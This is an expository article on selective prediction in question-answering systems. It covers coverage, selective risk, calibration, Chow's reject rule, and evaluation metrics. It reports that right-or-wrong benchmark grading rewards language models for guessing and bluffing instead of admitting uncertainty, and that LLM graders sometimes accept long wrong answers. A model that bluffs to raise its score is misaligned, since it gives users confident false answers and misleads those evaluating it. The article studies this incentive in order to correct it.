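# The tradeoff between answer coverage and error rate in question-answering systems

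## What does a question-answering system give up when it may decline to answer?

A question-answering system may decline to answer when it lacks the knowledge or evidence to answer reliably. This can lower its error rate, because it can withhold the answers most likely to be wrong, but it also leaves unanswered some questions that it would have got right. The same tradeoff applies to any system that can decline, from the medical expert systems of the 1970s to today's large language models. Researchers study it under the name "selective prediction".

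Refusing a harmful request is different from declining to answer because the answer might be wrong. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may well be able to answer correctly, but it refuses because the answer could cause harm.

### Right, wrong and declined

Suppose a system receives $N$ questions, answers $R$ of them rightly and $W$ wrongly, and declines the rest. Three ratios describe the result:

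$$\text{coverage } c=\frac{R+W}{N},\qquad \text{selective risk } r=\frac{W}{R+W},\qquad \text{accuracy}=\frac{R}{N}=c\,(1-r)$$

Coverage is the share of all questions that the system answers, rightly or wrongly. Selective risk is the share of its answers that are wrong. Accuracy here is the share of all questions that it answers correctly, so declining a question lowers accuracy as much as answering it wrongly. Many papers instead use "accuracy" for the share of given answers that are right, which is one minus selective risk. A system that answers 10 questions out of 100 and gets 9 right has a selective risk of 10% and an accuracy of 9%, but its accuracy under the other definition is 90%.

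Let $a$ be the system's accuracy when it answers everything, $c$ the fraction of questions it answers when it may decline, and $r$ the error rate among those answers. Declining then removes $a-c(1-r)$ right answers and $(1-a)-cr$ wrong ones per question asked. *Post-Abstention* (Varshney and Baral, 2023) gives the example of a system with 70% accuracy that, once it may decline, answers 71% of questions and gets 85% of those right. Out of 100 questions, its right answers fall from 70 to about 60 and its wrong answers from 30 to about 11. It therefore avoids roughly 19 errors but loses about 10 right answers.

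The system decides which questions to decline by giving each answer a confidence score, used to rank answers by how likely they are to be right. The score might be the probability that a language model assigns to its answer, a percentage that the model generates as text, or the share of repeated attempts that produce the same answer. The system gives the answer if the score reaches a threshold $\tau$ and declines otherwise.

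El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, gave selective prediction its general formal treatment. They describe a selective classifier as a pair of functions $(f,g)$. The function $f$ produces an answer to the input $x$, and $g(x)$ is 1 if the system gives that answer and 0 if it declines (they also allow values in between, as probabilities). Coverage and risk are then

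$$\Phi(f,g)=E[g(X)],\qquad R(f,g)=\frac{E[\ell(f(X),Y)\,g(X)]}{\Phi(f,g)}$$

where the loss $\ell$ is, in the simplest case, 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The averages run over everything the system might meet, so nobody knows them exactly, and the ratios from a test set only estimate them. El-Yaniv and Wiener credit the idea of a reject option to papers by Chow from 1957 and 1970, also the origin of a rule for deciding when to decline. The definitions have carried over to language models with little change, for instance in the work of Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*.

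### A worked example

A system's answers to ten questions, sorted from most to least confident, might be right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong, and wrong. Lowering the confidence threshold step by step lets through one more answer at a time.

| Answers given | Newest answer | Coverage | Selective risk | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 2 | right | 20% | 0% | 20% |
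| 3 | right | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| 4 | wrong | 40% | 25% | 30% |
| 5 | right | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| 6 | right | 60% | 17% | 50% |
| 7 | wrong | 70% | 29% | 50% |
| 8 | right | 80% | 25% | 60% |
| 9 | wrong | 90% | 33% | 60% |
| 10 | wrong | 100% | 40% | 60% |

The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk (vertical) against coverage (horizontal). In this example, risk is zero up to 30% coverage, jumps to 25%, falls to 17% at 60% coverage, rises to 29%, falls back to 25%, and then rises to 40% at full coverage. IBM's engineers plotted the same curve for Watson, their quiz-playing system, but put the share of correct answers on the vertical axis, which turns the curve upside down.

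The threshold sets the operating point, the place on the curve where the system runs. In this example, lowering coverage from 100% to 80% removes two errors and no right answers. Going from 80% to 60% removes one error and one right answer. Removing the last error means lowering coverage to 30%, which loses three of the six right answers in total. There is no reason to run at 40%, since 60% coverage has a lower risk.

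A curve dips whenever the newly admitted answers are right more often than the ones already admitted. With ten questions that is mostly luck, but it happens in larger tests too. Varshney and Baral trained a very small model on questions about Wikipedia passages and tested it on DROP, a reading test that requires counting and arithmetic. Raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.68 cut coverage from 48.8% to 43.1% but raised selective risk from 84.5% to 85.0%.

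*DRIFT* (2026) reports a more typical curve for Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open language model, on trivia questions. A separate detector computes the confidence score from the model's internal representation of the question. Selective risk is 14.3% at full coverage, 8.4% at 80%, 4.4% at 60% and 2.3% at 40%. Out of 100 questions, declining the first 20 removes about 8 errors and 12 right answers. Declining the next 20 removes 4 errors and 16 right answers, and declining another 20 removes fewer than 2 errors and 18 right answers. The number of right answers lost for each error avoided therefore rises from about one and a half to more than ten.

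### The best and the worst possible ranking

How good a curve can get depends on $a$. Suppose the score ranks perfectly, so that every right answer comes before every wrong one. As long as $c\le a$, the system gives only right answers and its risk is zero. Past that point it has run out of right answers: it gives $aN$ right ones and $(c-a)N$ wrong ones, and the wrong share is $(c-a)/c$. Hence

$$r_{\text{perfect}}(c)=\max\!\left(0,\;1-\frac{a}{c}\right)$$

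If instead the score carries no information, the system in effect answers a random selection of the questions. A random selection contains the same share of errors as the whole, on average, so

$$r_{\text{useless}}(c)=1-a\quad\text{at every coverage.}$$

Declining to answer then does not lower the error rate. A score that tends to rank wrong answers above right ones does even worse, but reversing its order would fix that. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call the distance from the perfect curve the selective classification gap. The flat line is the usual baseline at the other end, as in *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a paper on identifying molecules from mass spectra.

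For the ten answers, $a$ is 0.6. At 60% coverage, the selective risk is zero for perfect ranking, 17% for the system, and 40% for useless ranking. At 80% coverage, the system matches perfect ranking because it has already given all six right answers. A common summary is the area under the risk–coverage curve. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) defines it as the average of the selective risks after one answer, two answers, and so on up to $N$. In the example, this average is 0.19 for the system, 0.11 for perfect ranking, and 0.40 for useless ranking, so the system is about a quarter of the way from perfect to useless ranking.

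Another summary, the AUROC, measures how well the scores rank answers, regardless of overall accuracy. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with 0.5 for useless ranking and 1 for perfect ranking. In the example, 20 of the 24 possible pairs are in the right order, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. The system must still withhold half of its right answers to eliminate all its errors, even though 0.83 seems high.

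In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) estimate how many right answers a language model loses when it declines to answer questions it is unsure about. In the studies they review, the AUROC of models' confidence scores on realistic factual questions mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulate a model that is wrong 25% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its error rate to 5%, the model must discard 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it still loses about 28%. If the scores ranked every right answer above every wrong one, it could reach 5% without losing any. The exact percentages depend on the score distribution in the simulation, but a loss of this order seems hard to avoid with present scores. Yona and colleagues would rather have the model give doubtful answers with a hedge, an option not covered by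 sorting responses into right, wrong and declined.

The perfect curve is also a benchmark that can be drawn only after learning which answers were right. El-Yaniv and Wiener asked what a learner can guarantee in advance. They assume labels without noise and a known collection of candidate rules, one of which is exactly correct. The learner answers only where all the candidates that fit its training examples agree, so it is never wrong. They prove that no other error-free strategy can have higher coverage. If the collection is finite, the guaranteed maximum share of declined cases shrinks in proportion to one over the number of training examples. If it is infinite, there may be no useful guarantee. Even with simple linear classifiers, a learner must decline every case under some input distributions to be certain of zero errors.

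### Three ways a system can change

A new version of a system may make fewer mistakes for three reasons. First, more of its answers may be right. If the fourth answer in the example becomes right, risk falls at every coverage level from 40% up, and is 30% at full coverage. Second, the system may rank its answers better. If that wrong answer instead moves from fourth to sixth place, risk at full coverage stays at 40%, but risk at 50% coverage falls from 20% to zero. Third, the system may only have moved its threshold, which leaves the curve unchanged. If the threshold moves from after the eighth answer to after the sixth, selective risk falls from 25% to 17% and the system gives one fewer right answer.

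Nobody can tell from a single measurement of coverage and error rate whether a system has improved or only declines more questions. Yona and colleagues complain that claims of reduced hallucination (a model's false statements) often amount to "simply sliding along the existing tradeoff curve", and they ask researchers to show that a method keeps more correct answers at the same error rate.

A system's threshold for responding can change while its ability to tell cases apart barely does. Direct evidence for this comes from AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with tools, and concerns whether to act rather than whether to answer. *AgentAbstain* (2026) compares successive models on tasks that an agent should or should not decline. It uses two measures from signal detection theory, $d'$ for the ability to tell the two kinds of task apart and the criterion for the readiness to respond. The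 first is calculated as $d'=z(\text{hit rate})-z(\text{false-alarm rate})$, where hits are correct responses, false alarms are unwarranted ones, and $z$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. From one DeepSeek generation to the next, $d'$ barely changed (1.27 to 1.32) while the criterion shifted clearly towards acting. GPT-5.5 separated the cases better than GPT-5.4 (1.78 against 1.37) and was also readier to act.

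In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) found two models with nearly equal balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, on a test of when to call a tool, although one rarely called it and the other called it on most examples. They also shifted the decision criterion of several models by training each on outputs from a copy of itself with altered internal activations, and saw no significant change in the models' ability to tell cases apart.

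A more accurate model is not necessarily better at ranking its answers by how likely they are to be correct. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, tested four small open models on trivia questions. The least accurate model, at 48%, had the best ranking (AUROC 0.85), and the most accurate, at 63%, had the worst (0.76). This pattern did not hold on a second set of questions, where accuracy and the informativeness of the confidence score had no rank correlation.

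A system can answer a sensible share of questions and still choose badly which ones to answer. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it or hand it to a stronger system. One model chose to solve 82.4% of maths problems itself, close to the 81.8% it was able to solve. But only 79.0% of its individual decisions were right, and picking problems at random at the same rate would have given about 71%. The training can also change what the model knows. Models trained on bare "solve" or "delegate" labels retained on average only about a third of their original maths performance, so a fair comparison has to measure knowledge again after training.

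### Ranking and calibration

A confidence score can be good in two senses. It ranks well if right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. It is well calibrated if the scores match how often the answers are right, so that about 80% of answers scored at 80% are right. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, treat these as two tasks, and a system can succeed completely at one and fail at the other.

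Suppose the ten-answer system gives every answer a score of 60%. Its calibration is perfect, since six of the ten are right, but its ranking is useless because any threshold accepts either all the answers or none. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) imagine the opposite case, someone who gives 100% to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one. The ranking is perfect, so a threshold between the two scores removes all the wrong answers without rejecting any right ones. But the calibration is terrible, because answers with a score of 99% are always wrong.

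The risk–coverage curve depends only on how the system ranks its answers by confidence. A threshold selects the answers at the top of the ranking, and rescaling the scores without changing their order leaves the same answers there. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, tested this with exam questions in English and 16 African languages. If a model may err no more often than it does in English, it can answer only 7.6% of the questions in the African languages, even taking its most confident answers first. Recalibrating the scores for each language made them match actual accuracy more closely but did not change that share. Rabanser and Papernot found much the same in image classifiers. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that can change the order slightly, improved calibration but hardly changed the gap to perfect ranking. Averaging several independently trained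 networks, which does reorder the answers, narrowed the gap most.

Calibration matters when someone has to choose the threshold. With calibrated scores, a threshold of 80% keeps the expected selective risk at or below 20%, because the answers that pass have on average at least an 80% chance of being right. At the same threshold, the system that scores its wrong answers at 99% gives all ten answers, including four wrong ones.

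## When should a system decline, and how should declining be scored?

The best threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the benefit of a right one. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $\lambda$ points and declining earns nothing. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then earns $p-\lambda(1-p)$ points on average. The system should give it if that is more than zero, the value of declining, which is the case when

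$$p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

If the system loses $d$ points for declining, perhaps because the user then has to look elsewhere, the threshold falls to $(\lambda-d)/(1+\lambda)$. With a penalty of $\lambda=3$ and $d=0.5$, it falls from 75% to 62.5%.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow derived this rule in 1957 for machines that read printed characters, and returned to it in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). He used costs instead of points. As *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2023) summarizes the rule, the system declines when the expected loss from answering exceeds the cost of declining.

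The table below applies the rule to the trivia results for Qwen-2.5-7B in *DRIFT*, where selective risk fell from 14.3% at full coverage to 2.3% at 40% coverage. The four columns on the right give the points the model would earn per 100 questions.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Answer only above | 100% coverage | 80% | 60% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 86 | 73 | 57 | 39 |
| 1 | 50% | 71 | 67 | 55 | 38 |
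| 3 | 75% | 43 | 53 | 49 | 36 |
| 9 | 90% | −43 | 13 | 34 | 31 |

Of these four levels of coverage, the best is 100% at penalties of 0 and 1, 80% at a penalty of 3, and 60% at a penalty of 9. At a penalty of 3, the system should withhold any answer with more than a 25% chance of being wrong. It therefore drops the least confident fifth of its answers, where about 38% are wrong, and keeps the next fifth, where 20% are wrong. At a penalty of 9, the limit is 10%, so the system also drops the second fifth but keeps the third, where 9% are wrong.

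Chow also worked out how the error rate changes as the threshold moves. A slight rise in the threshold $\tau$ withholds the answers that sit just above it, and a share $1-\tau$ of those are wrong. If $E$ is the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly and $D$ the share that it declines, then

$$\frac{dE}{dD}=-(1-\tau)$$

Declining 100 more questions near a confidence threshold of 75% removes about 25 errors and 75 right answers. An operator who trusts the probabilities can therefore calculate the error rate from the number of questions declined at each threshold, without marking any answers.

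Chow's rule answers a question only when the probability of being right meets a threshold. If the probabilities are true, no other rule with the same coverage makes fewer errors. Any other rule must answer some question with a lower chance of success while declining one with a higher chance, and swapping the two would improve it. But real systems only have estimates of these probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. In question answering, the classes might be subjects. If a system's scores for medical questions run 15 points too high, a threshold of 75% lets through medical answers with only a 60% chance of being right. Raising the threshold for medical questions to 90% would correct this.

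### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for declining. With no penalty for wrong answers, the threshold for answering is zero. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that declining is never the best response under such grading, whatever the model believes about the answer. Some answer must have a chance of being right, so giving it has an expected score above zero, while "I don't know" always scores zero.

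Someone who guesses a stranger's birthday is right about once in 365 tries. Over 10,000 such questions, a model that guesses scores about 27 points more than one that declines, but it also gives about 9,970 wrong dates. The gain is small, but right-or-wrong grading carries no penalty for the wrong dates, because it scores them the same as declining. Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students who are always taking an exam without negative marking.

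To see how common such grading is, they examined ten well-known benchmarks taken from four public leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine give no credit for "I don't know", including GPQA and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice exams), SWE-bench (software repairs that must pass a set of tests) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields). In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades responses to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. An admission of ignorance might get 3 or 4 points for being unhelpful, while a fair response with factual errors gets 5 or 6. Several of the ten benchmarks use language models as graders, and these sometimes accept a long wrong answer as right, which further rewards bluffing.

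Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and in some of them, such as a test of following formatting instructions, "I don't know" would hardly make sense as a response. HELM, the large collection behind one of the four leaderboards, also contains tests that give credit for that response. One describes a Christian and a Muslim fleeing from a bombing and asks who planted the bomb, which can't be determined from the text. *I-CALM* (2026), a paper on incentives for declining, notes that a substantial part of the research on declining concerns questions like this, where declining is the correct response. Right-or-wrong grading handles these questions well if the answer key lists "unknown", but it causes problems when a question has an answer that the model may not know.

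Humanity's Last Exam also reports a calibration error, but Kalai and colleagues point out that this doesn't measure how often a model's answers are wrong. A model that answers every question wrongly with 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated. If its answers were all correct and its confidence stayed at 0%, it would have the worst possible calibration, even though only its stated confidence would be wrong.

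The survey shows that guessing raises scores on the benchmarks that developers advertise, but it does not measure how much of the guessing in today's models comes from this incentive. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data, training methods and finished models partly by their benchmark scores, so they are reluctant to adopt a method that reduces errors but also lowers accuracy. This is plausible, but the paper reports no experiment in which a developer changed the grading and obtained a different model.

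### Two OpenAI models rescored

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post accompanying the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The first three columns below come from the post. The other three are scores in points per 100 questions, calculated from those figures with penalties of 0, 1 and 3.

| System | Right | Wrong | Declined | Penalty 0 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 |
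|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| Always declines | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The older o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini but makes almost three times as many errors. Per 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini gives 2 fewer right answers and 49 fewer wrong ones. If a right answer is worth 1 point, it therefore scores higher under any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer. Few users would consider a right answer more than 25 times as good as a wrong one is bad, so the newer model is better on these questions for nearly any purpose.

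At a penalty of 1, however, a program that always prints "I don't know" scores zero, which is higher than both models. A system scores above zero only if its ratio of right to wrong answers exceeds the penalty $\lambda$. This holds for o4-mini up to a penalty of 0.32 and for gpt-5-thinking-mini up to 0.85. Although gpt-5-thinking-mini is the more cautious of the two, 54% of the answers it gives are wrong.

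Either model might still do better than declining every question. Neither had been told about a penalty, and each might score above zero if it gave only its most confident answers. That depends on how well its confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, which can't be determined from the three percentages.

### Why pretraining produces errors

Grading may explain why models keep guessing after developers have tried to stop them. Kalai and colleagues separately trace the origin of the false statements to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Their explanation holds even if everything in that text is true.

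The argument links writing true statements to recognising them. Let $\mathcal V$ be the set of valid texts and $\mathcal E$ the set of plausible texts that contain an error. Imagine a test that presents a valid text from the training distribution half the time and a randomly chosen false one the other half. Any language model can take this test: it accepts a text if its own probability of producing that text is above $1/|\mathcal E|$, and rejects it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

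$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{test}}-\frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|}-\delta$$

where $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model produces a false text and $\text{err}_{\text{test}}$ is its error rate on the test. The term $\delta$ is a gap between the model and its training distribution, namely the difference in the total probability they give to the texts that the model accepts.

The factor of 2 comes from comparing two probabilities. If the model wrongly accepts a false text, it produces that text with a probability above $1/|\mathcal E|$, but the text makes up only $1/(2|\mathcal E|)$ of the test, so the mistake adds at least twice as much to the false output as to the test error. If the model wrongly rejects a valid text, it produces that text with a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal E|$. When $\delta$ is small, the model still gives the rejected texts about as much total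 probability as they have in the training data. The valid texts among them receive at most $|\mathcal V|/|\mathcal E|$ of that probability, and the false ones receive the rest.

Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small. If $\delta$ were large, scaling the probabilities of all accepted texts by a common factor would improve the model's fit to its data, and training would make that adjustment. A small $\delta$ is a weak form of calibration, but it concerns the probability of producing a text rather than a confidence score attached to a finished answer.

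The difficulty of the test depends on the kind of fact. A model can learn to recognise misspelled words it has never seen because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so it can't tell a true birthday from a false one without having come across it. For such arbitrary facts, the paper shows that the error rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This share matters because it approximates the probability that the next fact will be new, an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. National capitals appear many times each, and models rarely get them wrong.

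The full theorem subtracts some corrections from this figure. For birthdays, where there are 364 wrong dates, one correction is about half a percentage point. Another is $(35+6\ln N)/\sqrt N$ for $N$ training examples, which is about half a point when $N$ is a billion but 12 points when $N$ is a million, so the bound is useful only for very large training sets. The bound also does not cover other causes of error. Models often invent references to books and articles even though most publications are mentioned in many places, and Kalai and colleagues suspect that a neural network is a poor way to store a catalogue.

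The theorem holds however many examples of "I don't know" the training data contains, so adding more does not remove the problem. But Kalai and colleagues argue that false answers are avoidable. A program that answers a fixed list of questions, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and declines everything else never gives a false answer. It avoids the bound because its output looks nothing like ordinary text, which makes $\delta$ large. Later training can move a language model toward this behavior if its developers want it to decline.

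### Stating the penalty in the question

Exams have long penalized wrong answers to discourage guessing. Several Indian entrance exams do so, and the American SAT once deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong choice among five options. With that penalty, Chow's rule sets the confidence threshold for answering at 20%. A blind guess has the same chance of being right, so random guessing gained nothing on average.

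Kalai and colleagues propose two changes to how such penalties work in tests of language models. They want the penalty written into each question, and they want it in the tests that developers already compete on, because a separate test of hallucination counts for little next to many others that reward guessing. The instruction would tell the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, since a mistake costs $t/(1-t)$ points and "I don't know" earns zero. This is Chow's rule turned round, with the threshold given and the penalty calculated from it. (For a threshold of 75% the 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2, a slip, since its own formula gives 3.)

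Kalai and colleagues argue for stating the penalty for a wrong answer because nobody could agree on a hidden one. The harm from an error varies, and a made-up meaning for an acronym does less harm than a made-up load limit for a lift. The AA-Omniscience index, a score for factual knowledge, uses a penalty of 1, which suits only a user who wants answers that are more likely right than wrong. The size of a hidden penalty determines whether a model that declines often outscores one that rarely does, whereas a single model can do best under every stated penalty by adjusting how confident it must be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues call this ability behavioural calibration. A tester can check it by comparing right and wrong answers across several stated confidence thresholds, without asking the model for a percentage.

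The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), calls a question with stated grading an "open rubric" and replaces the penalty with an equivalent reward for declining. A right answer earns 1, declining earns $t$ and a wrong answer earns 0. The threshold is again $t$, but Kalai and colleagues find the incentive easier to grasp in this form. If declining earns 75% of the credit, an answer is worth giving only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

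This version adds an experiment that tests a consistency check on SimpleQA with four leading models of 2025. The model answers each question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it declines. Each table cell shows the result per 100 questions, first without the check and then with it. The error counts are calculated from the published scores at penalties of 0 and 1.

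| Model | Accuracy, grading unstated | Errors, grading unstated | Accuracy, grading stated | Score at stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

With ordinary grading, the check lowers every model's accuracy, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it, even though it removes 30 of GPT-5's errors while losing 7 right answers. With stated grading, the check improves every score, including accuracy. Accuracy rises because, when the stated penalty for wrong answers is zero, the check picks the better of the two answers instead of declining. Even if the penalty is hidden, a penalty of 1 favours the check, which raises GPT-5's score from 5 to 28 on questions that never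 mention a penalty.

Even without the check, models adjust their answers when the question states the penalty. With a stated penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 5 to 18 and Grok 4's from 2 to 22. Claude Opus 4.5 had been declining about a third of the questions, and its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the question included an instruction to guess.

The models do not adjust enough to the stated penalties. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the check scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question. A model that knew its chances of being right would average at least zero, because it would answer only when its expected score was positive. These models were overconfident, and an instruction to answer only above 75% confidence is of limited use to a model that estimates its chance of being right at 80% when it is actually 50%.

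Kalai and colleagues also reran the comparison of the two small OpenAI models, with the newer one now called GPT-5-mini. When the grading rule was not stated, GPT-5-mini again had lower accuracy than o4-mini (16.0% against 20.6%) and a far lower error rate (20.8% against 76.8%). When the question included an instruction to guess, GPT-5-mini had the higher accuracy, 21.8% against 20.2%. It could therefore answer slightly more questions correctly than o4-mini, but this did not show in the first condition because it declined more often.

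The rerun also gives a rough measure of how well GPT-5-mini chose what to decline. When told to guess, it answered about 62 more questions in every 100, which added about 6 right answers and 56 wrong ones. About 9% of the additional answers were right, compared with 43% of those it gave without being told to guess. By Chow's rule, it should withhold the additional answers if the penalty for a wrong answer is above 0.1.

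### Objections

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, entirely reject the view that incentives explain hallucination. They argue that a language model works with relations between words, without any connection to the things the words describe, and has no mechanism for detecting when it has passed from completing a pattern to stating a falsehood. If they are right, hallucination is part of how such models work, and no change in grading could correct it.

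The strong form of this claim, that a model has no means of telling its true statements from its false ones, does not fit the evidence. If it were true, confidence scores would be useless for ranking answers, but in the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed, the scores mostly ranked answers far better than chance. GPT-5-mini was also right about five times as often on the questions it chose to answer as on those it had to be told to guess. According to OpenAI's post, knowing one's limits can be easier than knowing the answer. For example, a small model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori.

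A weaker form of the objection still holds. Grading can lead a developer to move the threshold, but that alone does not improve the risk–coverage curve. Penalties also reward models with more knowledge or better-ranked answers, and developers can use them in training as well as testing, but a penalty does not itself supply the missing information. The negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9 are what one would expect if models have some knowledge of their limits, but not enough.

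Other objections, several of them raised by Kalai and colleagues, concern the instruction that states the confidence threshold. People who use a chatbot rarely say how sure they want it to be, so a model that behaves well when the question names a threshold may still guess when it does not. A test with unstated but sensible penalties would be closer to real use, and would also measure whether a model can judge how serious an error would be. Kalai and colleagues still prefer stated penalties, because otherwise somebody would have to decide how heavily to penalize each error.

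Sorting responses into right, wrong and declined is also crude. It treats a date that is off by a day the same as one that is off by a century, and it has no category for a hedged answer such as "probably 1912, but check". It works poorly for long responses too, because under the 2025 paper's definition, one false statement makes a biography with forty statements an error. The paper acknowledges that degrees of error would be more natural for such responses.

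### Earlier scores that reward knowing when to answer

Organisers of question-answering contests had met the problem long before. In 2002 the question-answering track of TREC, an annual evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, required each system to give exactly one response to each of 500 questions and to sort the responses from most to least confident. The confidence-weighted score for $Q$ questions was

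$$\text{CWS}=\frac1Q\sum_{i=1}^{Q}\frac{\text{right answers among the first } i}{i}$$

The closer a right answer is to the top of the list, the more terms of the sum it counts in. The ten sorted answers in the earlier example score 0.81. If all the right answers came first, the score would be 0.89.

Under this score, a system had no way to decline when it was unsure. It could respond "NIL", but this was a claim that the document collection held no answer, and the assessors marked it right or wrong like any other response. The score combined accuracy with the quality of the ranking. On ten questions, a system with 60% of its answers right and a perfect ranking scores 0.89, while one with 80% right and a useless ranking scores 0.80. Whether the first system should score higher depends on whether anybody intends to use the ranking.

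Peñas and Rodrigo (2011), in *A Simple Measure to Assess Non-response*, proposed a score called c@1 for systems that do decline. With $n$ questions, of which the system answers $n_R$ rightly and leaves $n_U$ unanswered, it is

$$c@1=\frac1n\left(n_R+n_U\,\frac{n_R}{n}\right)$$

The c@1 measure gives each unanswered question partial credit equal to the system's accuracy over all questions, as if the system would have got the same share of the unanswered ones right. A system with 50 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 30 declined questions earns $(50+30\times0.5)/100=0.65$. If it had answered those 30 questions wrongly, it would have scored 0.50. A system that answers everything scores its accuracy, and one that declines everything scores zero, so a system can't gain by declining every question. The two OpenAI models score 0.33 (gpt-5-thinking-mini) and 0.24 (o4-mini), so c@1 also reverses their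 order on accuracy.

The c@1 formula implies a penalty for wrong answers, even though its users don't choose one. Suppose the system with 50 right and 30 declined answers one more question. A right answer would raise its score from 0.650 to about 0.658 and a wrong one would lower it to 0.645, so answering raises the expected score if the chance of being right is above 39%. By Chow's rule, that threshold corresponds to a penalty of about 0.6. The implied penalty rises with the system's accuracy. To maximize c@1, a system that answers everything with 90% accuracy should decline a question unless it is about 90% sure, while one with 20% accuracy should answer at anything above about 20%. The metric therefore encourages the weaker system to guess more, which is hard to justify if the same users will read both systems' answers.

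### Measuring the whole curve

A score with a fixed penalty evaluates a system at one operating point, whereas the area under the risk–coverage curve averages the selective risks at every point and so evaluates the whole ranking. Each term in the TREC sum is one minus the selective risk after $i$ answers, so the area equals one minus the TREC score, $1-\text{CWS}$, which is 0.19 in the ten-answer example.

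Even a perfect ranking has some area whenever the system makes errors, so Geifman and colleagues subtract that area and call the rest the excess area, which is 0.08 in the example. This makes it easier to compare the rankings of systems with different accuracy, although it does not completely remove the influence of accuracy.

The usual objection is that the area averages over operating points nobody would use. A help desk that has to answer at least 40% of its questions gains nothing from a low error rate at 10% coverage, but the area weights all coverage levels equally. Suppose the wrong answer in fourth place moves up to first. Selective risk stays the same at every coverage from 40% up, so the help desk is unaffected. But the area almost doubles, from 0.19 to 0.37, close to the 0.40 of a useless ranking.

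The jump is so large because selective risk is the number of errors divided by the number of answers given. If only the first answer is wrong, the risk is 100% after one answer, 50% after two and 33% after three. With ten questions, an error on the first answer adds 29 times as much to the area as an error on the last.

Traub and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, propose to divide by the number of questions instead. Their generalised risk is the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly, which equals coverage times selective risk. The area under this curve is 0.14 in the ten-answer example, against 0.10 for a perfect ranking and 0.22 for a useless one. Moving the wrong answer from fourth to first place raises it only to 0.17. On a large test, with accuracy $a$ at full coverage, the new area is

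$$\text{AUGRC}=(1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a)+\tfrac12(1-a)^2$$

The first term falls as the ranking improves and the second depends only on accuracy, so the difference between two systems can be split into the part due to ranking and the part due to accuracy. Traub and colleagues compared 13 kinds of confidence score on six sets of images. On five of the six, the order of the scores under the new measure differed from their order under the old one.

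The score under Chow's penalties can also be written in terms of generalised risk. A system with coverage $c$ and generalised risk $G$ earns an average of $c-G$ points per question for its right answers and loses $\lambda G$ for its wrong ones, so it scores $c-(1+\lambda)G$. Averaged over all levels of coverage, this becomes $\tfrac12-(1+\lambda)\,\text{AUGRC}$. For any penalty $\lambda$, the system with the smaller AUGRC therefore has the higher average score.

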